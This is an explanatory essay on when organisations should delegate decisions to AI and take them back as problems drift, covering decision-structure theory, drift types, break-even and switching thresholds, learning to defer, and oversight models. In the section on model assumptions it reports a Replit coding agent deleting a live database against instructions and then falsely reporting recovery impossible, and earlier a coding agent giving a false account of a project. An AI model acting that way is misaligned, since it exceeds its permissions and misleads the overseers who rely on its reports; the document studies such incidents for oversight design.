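# Deciding which decisions to delegate to AI when problems change over time

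## What it means to delegate a decision and for a problem to lose structure

An organisation delegates a decision to a computer system when it lets the system make that decision without a person approving each case. Many retailers delegate stock reordering, and many banks delegate the approval of small loans. A decision support system (DSS) helps a person decide but leaves the decision to that person. Management researchers began using the term in the early 1970s. The delegation boundary separates the decisions a system makes from those people make.

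Organisations usually draw that boundary after a test, which measures performance on the problem as it was at the time. If the problem later changes, the organisation may need to withdraw the delegation, which means returning the decision, wholly or partly, to people or to a simpler rule. It may want to delegate the decision again once conditions settle. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, so after a withdrawal somebody has to take those back as well.

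### Stock reordering as a delegated decision

Take a shop that sells ten water filters a day, 360 days a year, from a supplier who always delivers seven days after an order. The shop has to decide when to order and how much. It will sell 70 filters while it waits for a delivery, so with a reserve of 30 it should reorder when stock falls to 100. For the quantity, managers have long used the economic order quantity, a formula that balances the fixed cost of placing an order against the cost of keeping goods in storage:

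Q = √(2DK / h)

Here D is yearly demand, K the fixed cost of one order and h the yearly cost of holding one unit. With a demand of 3,600, a cost of $50 per order and a holding cost of $4, the formula gives 300 filters. A computer can do all of this unsupervised. Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, chose this very case as their example of a fully structured problem, on the condition that demand, delivery times and costs are all predictable. (Later writers cite the pair, who worked at MIT, as Gorry and Scott Morton.)

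If demand doubles, the best order quantity rises to about 424, but a shop that keeps ordering 300 pays only about 6% more in ordering and holding costs. Keeping the old reorder point is a much bigger problem because 100 filters now last only five days, which leaves the shelf empty for the last two days before each delivery. Still, anyone who knows the new demand can put it into the same formulas, so the decision remains routine.

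Reordering stock stops being routine when demand swings between five and forty units a day for reasons nobody understands, or when deliveries take anywhere from one week to two months. The system still calculates and places orders, but nobody knows which inputs are right. A buyer has to call the supplier, look for a substitute product, and perhaps ration the remaining stock.

Companies delegate the decision anyway because of the scale of retail. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, points out that a large retailer handles thousands of products at hundreds of locations, which makes manual monitoring impractical. Even a short period of inaccurate forecasts can cause shortages or surpluses that take weeks to correct.

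### Simon's phases and the 1971 grid

The terms for this difference come from *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) by Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence. Simon called a decision programmed to the extent that it recurs and the organisation has worked out a definite procedure for it. A nonprogrammed decision has no such procedure, because it is new, its structure is hard to grasp, or it matters enough to deserve individual treatment. He regarded the two as ends of a continuum.

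The last of those reasons is different because people may prefer not to rely on a procedure for an important decision even when one exists. Ginzberg and Stohr, in *Decision Support Systems*, define a DSS to cover situations where full automation is either not possible or not desirable. An organisation that delegates therefore has to ask both whether it can automate a decision and whether it should, and knowing how structured the problem is answers only the first question.

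Simon also divided decision-making into three phases. In the intelligence phase (he borrowed the military sense of the word), the decision maker looks for conditions that call for a decision. In the design phase, they invent and analyse possible courses of action, and in the choice phase, they select one. For the filters, intelligence means comparing the stock with the reorder point, design means working out the quantity, and choice means placing the order. Simon later added a fourth phase, review, in which the decision maker evaluates the earlier ones. A reordering system without review has no step for finding out that its reorder point is out of date.

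Gorry and Morton renamed Simon's two poles "structured" and "unstructured" and defined them by the phases. A problem is structured if a known procedure can carry out all three phases, semi-structured if one or two phases lack a procedure, and unstructured if all three lack one. These categories form the rows of their grid. The columns, which they took from the accounting scholar Robert Anthony, run from operational control (getting specific tasks done) through management control (seeing that managers use resources well) to strategic planning.

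Reordering high-volume parts is in the structured row. Investment management at a bank is in the semi-structured row because calculation can do part of the work but the rest takes judgement. Ginzberg and Stohr mention a portfolio system that several large banks used to support their investment managers. The unstructured row included job-shop scheduling, which means choosing which jobs to run on which machines and when. No good models for this existed in 1971. A decision's level in the company did not determine its row. An oil company's mix of large tankers, small tankers and pipelines counted as strategic but largely structured, because simulation models could work out the answer.

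Nearly all corporate computing went into structured operational control, but the decisions that most affected a company were in the grid's lower, less structured rows. Gorry and Morton intended the grid to encourage systems that would support managers with those decisions. Experimenters later tested whether the rows predict where such support helps.

### What moves a decision across the line

Gorry and Morton wrote that the line between the structured and unstructured halves of the grid "is moving down over time", so more and more decisions end up above it, where a system can handle them. They attributed this to better understanding and gave stock reordering as evidence. A well-paid middle manager used to decide when to reorder, and the manager's skill made a visible difference to profits. By 1971 a formula did better than most people, "on average" and "for the standard items". Both qualifications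 matter for delegation because the formula may not do better for unusual items or in unusual times.

Gorry and Morton also described the grid as "a static picture, a snapshot", meaning that it did not cover how organisations build systems, which would take a model of the process. They did not discuss decisions that go from structured back to unstructured, and later work on problem structuring often shared this one-way view. *Understanding Decision Problem Structuring by Executives* (Dillon, 2002) explicitly assumes that structuring only adds structure. That assumption is reasonable for an executive who works on a single decision for some weeks, but much less safe for a rule that runs unattended for years. Gorry and Morton complained that managers used static models of highly dynamic processes, and the same complaint applies to a reorder point that nobody has revised since the supplier moved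 abroad.

At least four causes can make a decision more or less structured, and they call for different responses. One is better understanding, the cause given in the 1971 paper, which usually makes a problem more structured. It can also make a problem less structured when closer study shows that an accepted rule left out something important, such as customers who switch to a rival brand when the shelf is empty.

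A more capable system can bring a decision within reach of automation without anyone understanding it better. A machine-learning model may forecast umbrella sales well although nobody can state the rule it applies. (How far the old categories still predict what AI can do is a question for recent evidence.)

The environment can give a problem more structure or less. Delivery times become predictable under a long-term contract and unpredictable when a port closes, however good the software is. Such a change is called drift when it happens after deployment and alters the cases a system receives or the right answers to them.

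Changed goals are probably the easiest cause to overlook. Suppose the shop becomes an emergency supplier to a hospital, and its owner now cares far more about never running out than about storage costs. The orders are wrong because the formula minimises a cost that no longer reflects what the owner wants. Demand and deliveries haven't changed and the forecasts are still accurate, so a check on forecast errors would not reveal the problem.

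### Whether structure belongs to the problem or to the solver

So far structure has looked like a property of the problem. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that it depends just as much on who or what is solving it. He thought a formal definition impossible and listed six conditions that people had proposed for a well-structured problem:

1. A definite test exists for any proposed solution.
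2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and the states in between.
3. It can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
4. It can represent any knowledge it may acquire about the problem.
5. If it acts on the outside world, its representation matches the laws of that world with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

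What is practicable depends on the solver's power, so the same problem may be well structured for one solver and not for another. Simon saw "no real boundary" between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess failed his conditions for a well-structured problem. A program can treat a single move as well structured by maximising an approximate score, but over a whole game the opponent's replies keep producing positions the program did not anticipate, and it has to redefine the problem each time. Reordering stock is similar, because each order is a small, well-defined calculation but keeping a shop stocked for ten years is not.

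The list also helps identify which conditions a change affects. A new goal invalidates the test in the first condition, and drift breaks the match with the world in the fifth. A faster computer relaxes the sixth, while better understanding mostly improves the representations in the second through fourth.

Moore and Chang argued in 1980, as Ginzberg and Stohr report, that a problem is structured or unstructured only with respect to a particular decision maker or group. *A Review and Critique of DSS* (Konsynski, Stohr and McGee, 1992) collects several competing definitions. Some authors rated the separate activities within each phase. Others started from decision theory and called a situation unstructured to the extent that its objectives conflict, its options are hard to find and their effects are uncertain. *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999), a study of how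 to divide work between people and automation, applies the word "structured" to the process of deciding rather than to the problem. On this account, a structured process completely prescribes a future decision, so it can contain only what its designers understood before the system went into operation.

This is a serious objection to any permanent list of decisions fit for automation. A chain with ten years of sales records and a shop that opened last month face the same question about filters, but their problems belong in different rows of the grid. The classification is still useful, because once an organisation has named the solver, the procedure and the conditions on which the procedure relies, it can check whether the problem is structured for that solver today. For the filters, the conditions are steady demand, predictable delivery and known costs. The shop can write these down when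 it delegates the decision and reconsider the delegation if any of them fails.

The system itself may not reveal such a failure. Simon observed that a problem solver fits new information into the formats it already has, which tends to preserve the existing formulation of the problem. For example, when a product sells out, the till records no sales, so a reordering system that equates sales with demand will order less of a product that customers want.

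### Covariate shift and concept drift

Machine-learning researchers describe drift in terms of probabilities. Let X stand for what a system knows about a case, here perhaps the season, the price and last week's sales, and Y for the correct answer, next week's demand. How often each combination occurs is the joint distribution P(X, Y), which has two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is the mix of cases, and P(Y | X) is the chance of each answer given the case. Covariate shift, or virtual drift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. In an example from *DriftGuard*, a rare kind of promotion becomes common, but customers respond to the discount as they always did. Concept drift, or real drift, is a change in P(Y | X). For example, after a rival opens across the street, the same discount in the same season sells half as many filters. Both can happen at once, which *Learner-based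 Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls mixed drift. Some papers use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution.

Real and virtual drift need different remedies. According to *What Changed?* (2026), a paper on telling them apart, real drift calls for retraining the model, while virtual drift calls for reweighting the existing data or collecting more. Retraining in response to virtual drift wastes labelled examples and can make the model's probabilities less reliable.

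Covariate shift is not always the milder of the two. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes a shift towards cases that used to be rare from an "expansionary" shift towards cases that are new to the model. If the filter shop starts to sell fresh fish, the system's old answers are still right, but it has no data on goods that spoil in two days.

*Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026) illustrates concept drift by comparing ordering policies under several changes in demand. One policy assumed that each period's demand is independent of the last, while the paper's own policy used the latest demand as a guide to the next. Under the original demand pattern, the independence policy cost 908.6 and the paper's policy cost 872.9. In a stress test where recent demand carried no information about the future, the ranking reversed, with the independence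 policy costing 848.9 and the paper's policy 869.8. When demand swung more widely, the paper's policy remained the cheapest. The gaps are only a few per cent, but the results support the paper's advice that managers should ask whether recent demand is still a reliable signal, not only whether demand has changed.

Whether a change counts as concept drift or covariate shift depends on which inputs the system receives. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (2026) simulates truck dealers who stock spare parts. A dealer's fleet may jump, say from 50 trucks to 75, or grow by one truck a week, and the paper labels both changes as concept drift. That is right for a forecaster that uses only past sales of parts, since the same inputs now go with higher demand. For a forecaster that also receives the number of trucks, either change is a covariate shift, because there are more trucks but each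 fails as often as before.

Drift also differs in pace. *CaDrift* (2026), which generates artificial data for drift research, distinguishes abrupt change, gradual change (old and new patterns coexist for a while) and incremental change (many small steps). It also includes recurrent drift, in which an old pattern returns, as seasonal patterns do. A shop that expects an old pattern to return has good reason to keep its old reordering rule.

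Drift is therefore different from loss of structure. If demand doubles, the problem has drifted, but the old formulas still work once someone enters the new figure. A problem loses structure when no known procedure gives the new answers, for instance because conditions change again before the shop has collected enough sales data to estimate them.

### Degrees of delegation

Withdrawal need not mean switching a system off, because several arrangements lie between advice and full autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this sort back to Sheridan and Verplank, who set out ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles under remote control. The car industry's levels of driving automation are a well-known descendant. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each with a name for the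 role that remains to the user. Applied to reordering, they might look like this:

| Level | Role of the user | Stock reordering at this level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The buyer plans and places orders, and asks the system for a forecast when needed |
| 2 | Collaborator | The buyer and the system share out the products, and the buyer can take over any order |
| 3 | Consultant | The system plans and places orders, and asks the buyer about matters such as coming promotions |
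| 4 | Approver | The system orders alone, except that specified risky orders need the buyer's approval |
| 5 | Observer | The system places every order, and the buyer can only monitor |

The first level is decision support. The fourth combines delegation with deferral, a rule under which the system passes individual cases to a person. A shop that loses confidence in its forecasts could move only its imported goods from the fifth level to the fourth.

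Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. An organisation may therefore have good reason to reduce a system's autonomy even if its performance hasn't declined. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue that oversight should depend on the task and its surroundings, with fixed checks in stable conditions and people stepping in as needed when uncertainty is high. They also want stricter control over actions that are hard to undo. An order that the supplier will cancel free of charge needs less supervision than one for a container of perishable fruit.

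Kaliardos and Hansman reviewed three long-standing methods for dividing work between people and machines: comparing the two task by task, automating whatever can be automated and leaving people the rest, and maximising some measure of utility. They found that these methods had rarely succeeded in practice, partly because the designer had to define the best division in advance, with limited information about the situations that would arise in use. One proposed improvement they mention is to let the operator or the automation shift tasks during operation, as a driver does with cruise control, but this often makes the system and its interface more complex.

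## Formal models of when to delegate and when to take a decision back

An organisation that has delegated a decision to AI seldom knows whether the environment has changed. It must decide from evidence such as a run of poor forecasts whether to leave the AI in charge or return the decision to people. Formal models compare the expected losses from these two choices. The simplest model needs only a little algebra, and research from 2025 and 2026 mostly adds complications that it leaves out.

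### The break-even probability

Suppose the water-filter shop has delegated its reordering. Mistakes in the system's orders cost an average of $2 per order while demand behaves as it did in the test, and $12 per order once the environment has changed. A buyer who orders by hand costs $5 per order in both environments, including the buyer's time. If p is the probability that the environment has changed, the expected cost of an order by the system is

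2(1 − p) + 12p = 2 + 10p

This is below $5 as long as p is below 0.3. The shop should therefore take the decision back once p rises above 0.3, even if it thinks that probably nothing has changed. The threshold is this low because failing to withdraw after a change wastes $7 per order, while withdrawing needlessly wastes only $3, which puts the threshold at 3/(3 + 7). Estimating p from data is a separate statistical problem.

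A change that makes the system perform worse may also make the buyer's job harder. If the buyer's cost rises from $5 to $8 in the changed environment, manual ordering has an expected cost of 5 + 3p, and the threshold rises to 3/7, or about 0.43. If manual orders in the changed environment cost more than $12, withdrawal never saves money, whatever the value of p. Evidence that a system has got worse is therefore not enough to justify withdrawal, because the organisation also needs to know how the fallback would perform under the same conditions.

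People may also lose skill while a system does their work. If disuse raises the buyer's cost to $7 in both environments, the threshold rises to 0.5. The shop then accepts more risk from the system because the buyer has become worse, not because the system has improved. At the threshold, either choice now costs the shop $7 per order instead of $5.

### Separate thresholds for withdrawal and return

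Switching has a cost too. Someone has to brief the buyer and hand over the open orders, then later retest the system before it returns. Suppose each switch costs $20 and the shop spreads this over the next 20 orders. This adds $1 per order to the option that requires a switch. While the system is in charge, switching to the buyer saves money only if 2 + 10p is above 5 + 1, so p must exceed 0.4. While the buyer is in charge, switching back saves money only if 2 + 10p + 1 is below 5, so p must be below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the shop should keep its current arrangement.

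The gap between the two thresholds keeps the shop from switching back and forth in response to noise. Suppose its estimate of p moves between 0.25 and 0.35 from week to week because sales are irregular. With a single threshold at 0.3, the shop would pay $20 at every crossing to save at most 50 cents per order, so it would need at least 40 orders to recover the money. With two thresholds, it would not switch. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way.

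The right width for the gap depends on how long the new arrangement will last. Over 100 orders, the switching cost is 20 cents per order, and the thresholds are 0.32 and 0.28. Over five orders, it is $4 per order, so withdrawal pays only above 0.7 and return never pays. A shop that expects a disturbance to pass within days may do best to keep its current arrangement, even if it is fairly sure the disturbance is real.

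This simple version leaves out the value of waiting for information. With p = 0.45 and 20 orders to go, withdrawal costs $120 in total and continued delegation $130, so under the rule the shop withdraws. But suppose a market report, due after two orders, will settle whether demand has changed. If the shop waits for the report and withdraws only on bad news, its expected cost is $82.30. If it withdraws at once and reverses on good news, its expected cost is $101.30. Waiting is better because the report comes soon and two bad orders do limited damage. If the report comes only after 15 orders, waiting costs $123.25 and immediate withdrawal $120, so the simple rule again gives the right answer.

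All these figures are averages, which makes them a poor guide where a single mistake could ruin the organisation.

### Incidents that make further incidents likelier

In the calculation so far, a bad order is evidence about the environment but does no further harm. When an AI agent works through a long task, however, it can rely on an early error in its later work. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location about five minutes into a session, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the source code containing that step. They call the first error an action incident and the second, a false account of the project, a state incident.

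Their model is a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. In the version they simulated, the rate at which incidents occur is

λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × (the fading effects of all earlier incidents)

Here μ is the baseline rate of incidents and e is checking effort, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Each incident temporarily raises the rate. Checking reduces this increase but does not change the baseline, so some incidents occur even with full checking.

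The project is always in one of two regimes. In the human-directed regime, a person decides what work to do and how much effort to spend checking the AI's suggestions. In the autonomous regime, the AI acts alone with a minimal automatic safeguard. The supervisor sets the rate ν of switching between regimes, and the average wait for a switch is 1/ν. Even at the highest rate in the simulations, the average wait was a quarter of a time unit in a project that lasted eight. The model is therefore about how to share out supervision over a long task. Yan and colleagues note that an organisation may need an immediate override for an emergency, which the model does not include.

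Real records give some support to the premise that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted their model to part of AgentLogs, a dataset of coding-agent sessions on GitHub, and tested its predictions on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. A model that took earlier incidents into account predicted the timing of new ones better than a model that did not, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). On ODCV-Bench, where agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals, the gain was 4.2 units per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

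This evidence is suggestive but not firm. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one incident, and on an earlier, smaller test set the interval for the gain in timing included zero. Errors may also cluster simply because hard tasks produce many of them, even if no error causes the next. In that case, catching an error early would not prevent later ones, although the model assumes it would.

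Yan and colleagues studied when to switch control between an AI and a person by training a policy on a simulated project with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They compared it with a policy that knew how many incidents had occurred but had no detailed memory of their timing, and with leaving either the AI or the person in control throughout. The score is the project's benefits minus operating costs, handoff fees and a penalty for unstable quality. All the scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

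| In control at the start | No switching | Switching, without memory of timing | Switching, with memory of timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | −98.1 | −95.0 | −93.6 |
| Person | −96.0 | −97.2 | −94.7 |

When the person started in control, being able to switch made results worse unless the policy also kept a record of when incidents had happened. An organisation that reassigns decisions on poor information may do worse than one that never reassigns them. Permanent human control produced the highest final quality and the least instability, but had the highest operating cost. The best policy improved on it mainly by saving on supervision.

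The results also depended heavily on the settings. When the AI started in control, the person was in control 1% of the time with knock-on effects at half their normal strength, 46% at normal strength and 74% at one and a half times normal. Doubling the handoff fee lowered the person's share of the time slightly, from 46% to 43%, if the AI started in control, but raised it from 58% to 82% if the person did. The gap between the two thresholds also favors whoever is already in control, because the fee discourages switching.

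### Giving a recommendation partial weight

An organisation can also reduce a system's influence by degrees. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes to mix the AI's recommendation with that of a reference process that the organisation has validated independently:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

A shop can set its order size by taking a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and the result of a standard formula, with weight α on the AI's recommendation. If the AI recommends 400 filters, the formula gives 300 and α is 0.25, the shop orders 325. The shop fully delegates the decision when α is one and fully takes it back when α is zero. The method suits quantities such as order sizes and investments, but it cannot settle a choice between two job candidates, where no halfway option exists.

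To set the AI's weight, Dixon assumes that the environment is in one of a finite number of hidden states and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each state as evidence comes in. Belief-at-Risk is then the product of three quantities: the uncertainty about the state, one plus the abruptness of the latest change in the probabilities, and the expected loss. The higher this value, the larger the penalty for giving the AI weight. The policy also takes into account how the weight chosen today affects what the organisation can learn later. The AI's stated confidence has no effect unless the evidence, the recommendations or the AI's track record change with it.

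Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones. Static delegation keeps the weight constant. A confidence threshold relies on the AI's stated confidence, while a reliability-only rule relies on its past record. Bayesian shrinkage pulls the decision quickly towards the reference process. The fifth imitates SR 11-7, US bank regulators' guidance on the risks of relying on models. All six policies received the same information in the same simulated markets.

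When the AI was persistently poor, Bayesian shrinkage scored highest on what Dixon calls governance utility, though only narrowly (−0.0016 to −0.0022). The adaptive policy scored highest when the AI was unstable, improving or good. Dixon concludes that an organisation does not need a complex method to reject a consistently bad AI, but that adaptive weights are worth the added complexity when quality changes. However, the score favours the adaptive policy because it penalises much the same things that the policy is designed to avoid. On risk-adjusted investment returns alone, the adaptive policy only tied with the confidence threshold for the best average rank.

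A second set of simulations gives a plainer measure, the average yearly growth of the investment over 500 runs:

| Quality of the AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Adaptive policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoided nearly all the damage from the failing AI, but an organisation that had never used the AI would have done almost as well. With a perfect AI, the policy gave up more than half of the available gain over the reference process.

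Dixon also replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of them deliberately degraded. The average weight was higher for reliable outputs (0.54) than for unreliable ones (0.17), as intended. The policy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was higher than that of the AI alone when outputs were unreliable (0.99 against 0.83), but lower when they were reliable (0.39 against 1.56).

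### Passing single cases to a person

The threshold p = 0.3 applies to every order at once, but a system may remain good at some cases after it has become bad at others. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that allocates cases one by one. The system learns both to predict an answer and to judge when an expert would do better. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the basic rule. For a case x, the ideal system defers if

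P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(most likely answer is right | x)

Suppose a system estimates that its best diagnosis of an X-ray has an 80% chance of being right, and a radiologist is right about 85% of such images. The system should pass the image to the radiologist. If it estimates a 95% chance for its diagnosis of the next image, it should keep that one. This comparison has the same form as the break-even rule but uses separate estimates for each case. It also has the same weakness, because a system that has not detected a change in the environment will go on keeping cases based on overconfident estimates.

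Most earlier methods assumed that the expert's reliability stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their method lets the expert's side of the comparison vary over time. A neural network with a memory uses the outcomes of recent deferrals to learn how the expert's accuracy tends to change.

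Mou and colleagues first tested it on image classification, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. The combined accuracy of system and expert rose from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. When they replayed 200 real answers from each annotator, the gains were similar, although the smallest could not be distinguished from chance. Tests on chest X-rays and hate speech also showed gains, but these tests used only simulated experts, and for the X-rays they exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

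Most of the benefit came from learning a regular pattern. When the network received no feedback about the expert, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped in a way not seen in the training data, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points in the case reported. A manager could get part of the overall benefit with a timetable that sends fewer cases to people at the end of a shift.

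The system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only in the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather this information. Similarly, once the shop takes ordering back from the system and the buyer places all the orders, the shop can't learn whether the system has become reliable again unless it keeps the system running in the background and compares its proposals with what happened.

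### Changing time series and changing experts

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies forecasting when the relation between past and future can change. At each step, the system either issues its own forecast or pays a fee for an expert's. It consults an expert when the expert's expected squared error plus the fee is lower than its own expected squared error. The system starts with an archive of forecasts from every expert available at that time, but during operation it sees only the expert forecasts it pays for.

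The archive shows how the experts' forecasts are correlated, so consulting one expert also gives the system information about the others. Within a regime, if two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one removes 64% of the variance in the system's prediction of the other. The system also keeps updating its estimate of an expert who is unavailable, and uses that estimate when the expert returns.

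On three real time series, for Delhi, Jena and Melbourne, the method had a lower total cost than eight rivals. It beat the best rival by about 10% for Jena and by under 2% for the other two. In the Delhi test, where each consultation carried a fee, the system consulted an expert in only eight of 472 rounds. The "experts" in these tests were simple statistical forecasting models, so the results don't cover fatigue, disuse or other human failings.

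A test on artificial data is more relevant to whether to prepare for change. Allowing for a switch between regimes reduced costs by 43% when the data did switch, and raised them by only about 2% when they did not. However, the researchers had given the method the data's true parameters, which no organisation would know.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) present a system that learns as it goes instead of from an archive. Experts come and go, and the system gets feedback only on the action it took, so it has to explore by sometimes choosing an action at random. In the main experiment, half of the decisions involved a random draw until about the 400th case, and the share then fell to a tenth by the 10,000th. This much exploration may be acceptable for sorting news articles, the task in the experiment, but hardly for treating patients.

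In return, the method has a mathematical guarantee that its excess loss over T decisions, compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The excess per decision therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, because halving the guaranteed limit takes eight times as many decisions. Under the stricter condition that one action is almost always clearly best, four times as many are enough.

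The guarantee offers less assurance in a changing world than it may seem to, because the best fixed rule in hindsight can itself be poor if the environment changed halfway through. Dang and colleagues also assume a fixed relation between the inputs and the right answers. Their assumption therefore allows covariate shift (a new mix of cases), but it allows concept drift (new right answers for the same cases) only if the inputs include something that reveals the drift, such as the date. Mou and colleagues likewise let the expert change but keep the task constant. Of these three extensions, only the one by Montreuil and colleagues directly models a change in the task.

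### Delegation changes the problems that arise

All these methods take the stream of cases as given, but an organisation usually has to decide whether to delegate before it knows which problems will come up. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the organisation should judge delegation by the likely problems, and that delegating can change which problems arise.

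They compare a principal, who may delegate, with an agent on three counts: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its "reach", meaning the options and situations open to it. Better accuracy can fail to make up for different values. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob first learns one value that the box does not contain, but his own payoff differs from hers by a constant, either +4 or −3. If Alice lets Bob decide, he sometimes opens a box she would rather leave shut and sometimes leaves a good one, and her average gain falls slightly to 1.92. (The score in the paper shows a wider gap, because its total omits two of the gains listed in its appendix.)

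A second example shows the effect of reach alone. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice gains 0.67 on average and Bob gains 1.90. Alice therefore does better by delegating to Bob, even though he decides no better than she does. Greater reach can also make delegation the worse choice, if it brings the agent into situations with much worse outcomes.

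Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent requires near-perfect agreement with it. Once the principal knows the agent's beliefs and values, her own preferences must match the agent's. Delegating only a particular kind of decision requires much less agreement. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain whenever it will rain and 40% whenever it won't. Someone who will only face bets on rain, and who would otherwise guess 50%, does at least as well by letting this forecaster decide, even though the forecaster's probabilities are badly off. This favours delegating a specific list of decisions over trusting the agent with all of them.

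The argument also affects the figures in the break-even rule. The shop's estimates of $2 and $12 probably come from orders like those its buyers used to place. An automated buyer that compares a hundred suppliers every hour will see offers that no human buyer saw, including some from sellers who have learned how it reacts. The average cost may then differ from the one measured in the test, even though customers still want the same filters. Withdrawal also becomes more complicated, because the buyer who takes over inherits a hundred supplier accounts instead of the original one.

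Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn when to delegate by repeatedly trying both delegating and deciding alone, then comparing the results. They add that this approach becomes less useful as the stakes rise. They assume that both sides consistently maximise expected utility, though they concede that this rarely holds in practice. They support their account with proofs and small worked examples rather than data.

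### What the models take for granted

None of these papers tests its rule on live decisions. Yan and colleagues' results on switching and Dixon's comparison with the five rival policies come only from simulations. The work on learning to defer uses real images, texts and time series, but most of its experts are simulated or are programs. How useful the results are to an organisation therefore depends on whether their assumptions hold there.

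Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees each incident as it occurs, and acknowledge that delays could let incidents pile up before anyone takes over. In the shop example, every order after an unnoticed change costs $7 more than it should. If the shop notices after 30 orders, it has lost $210, more than ten times the cost of a switch, and a more exact threshold would not have helped. Mou and colleagues tested delay and found that giving feedback at every tenth step instead of every step lowered performance by at most about 0.2 percentage points. However, their experts mostly followed a pattern that the system had already learned, and an organisation has no such pattern after an unexpected change.

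Reports from the system itself may not supply the missing information. Yan and colleagues describe how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. In their study of AgentLogs, reviewers identified the errors afterwards from the complete record, using evidence that a supervisor might not have had at the time.

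The models also require known costs. The shop can measure the $2 cost from its records, but the $12 cost applies in an environment it may never have seen. If the true cost there is $7, the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.3, and if it is $32, the threshold is 0.1. The simulations of Yan and colleagues were just as sensitive to costs. When the AI started in control, a 25% rise in the fixed cost of human control cut the person's share of time in control from 46% to 14%. An organisation unsure of its costs should probably calculate the threshold for a range of values and check whether its current estimate of p is clearly above or below the resulting thresholds.

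The hardest assumption to satisfy is that someone can list the possible states of the world in advance. The shop's rule has two environments, old and changed. Suppose there is also a third, with a probability of only 5%, in which the system's orders cost $40 each and the buyer's still cost $5. The expected cost of delegation rises by $1.90, and the probability of ordinary change above which the shop should take the decision back falls from 0.3 to 0.11. A shop that hadn't thought of the third environment would delegate far too readily.

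More data may not correct the omission. In Dixon's method, the probabilities of the listed states always add up to one, so evidence of an unlisted state only moves probability among the listed ones. Even with a complete list, the state rated most probable was the true one only 55% of the time in the simulations. The guarantees Montreuil and colleagues prove likewise require at least one of their candidate models to be accurate.

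This limits the models to familiar kinds of drift, such as a doubling of demand that someone thought to include. When a problem loses its structure, nobody can yet list the possible environments or say how bad a mistake would be in each. An organisation can still check whether any environment on its list explains the recent data reasonably well. If none does, its calculated p means little, and it has grounds to review the delegation even when p is below the threshold.

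## Laboratory experiments on decision aids in predictable and unpredictable tasks

The break-even rule requires figures for how well people decide with and without a system. Few companies can measure this, but experimenters can give the same problem to one group with a system and another without. They can also control how predictable the problem is, or make the system worse partway through. In most of these experiments a person still makes every decision, so the results are only indirect evidence about delegation.

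### An eight-week business game

Early claims that decision support systems (DSSs) worked relied mostly on anecdotes and case studies. *Decision Support System Effectiveness* (Sharda, Barr and McDonnell, 1988) reports a firmer test, which used an eight-week management game in a business strategy course. Students in two sections of the course played in teams of three, and only the teams in one section had a DSS. Those teams made significantly better decisions. They took longer at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week, so measuring only the first two weeks would have overestimated the extra time the system required. The DSS teams also reported more confidence and said they had considered more alternatives, but neither difference was statistically significant.

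Only one of the two classes had the DSS, so some other difference between the classes may explain part of the result. The teams kept their DSS to the end, whereas participants in a later experiment lost access to theirs.

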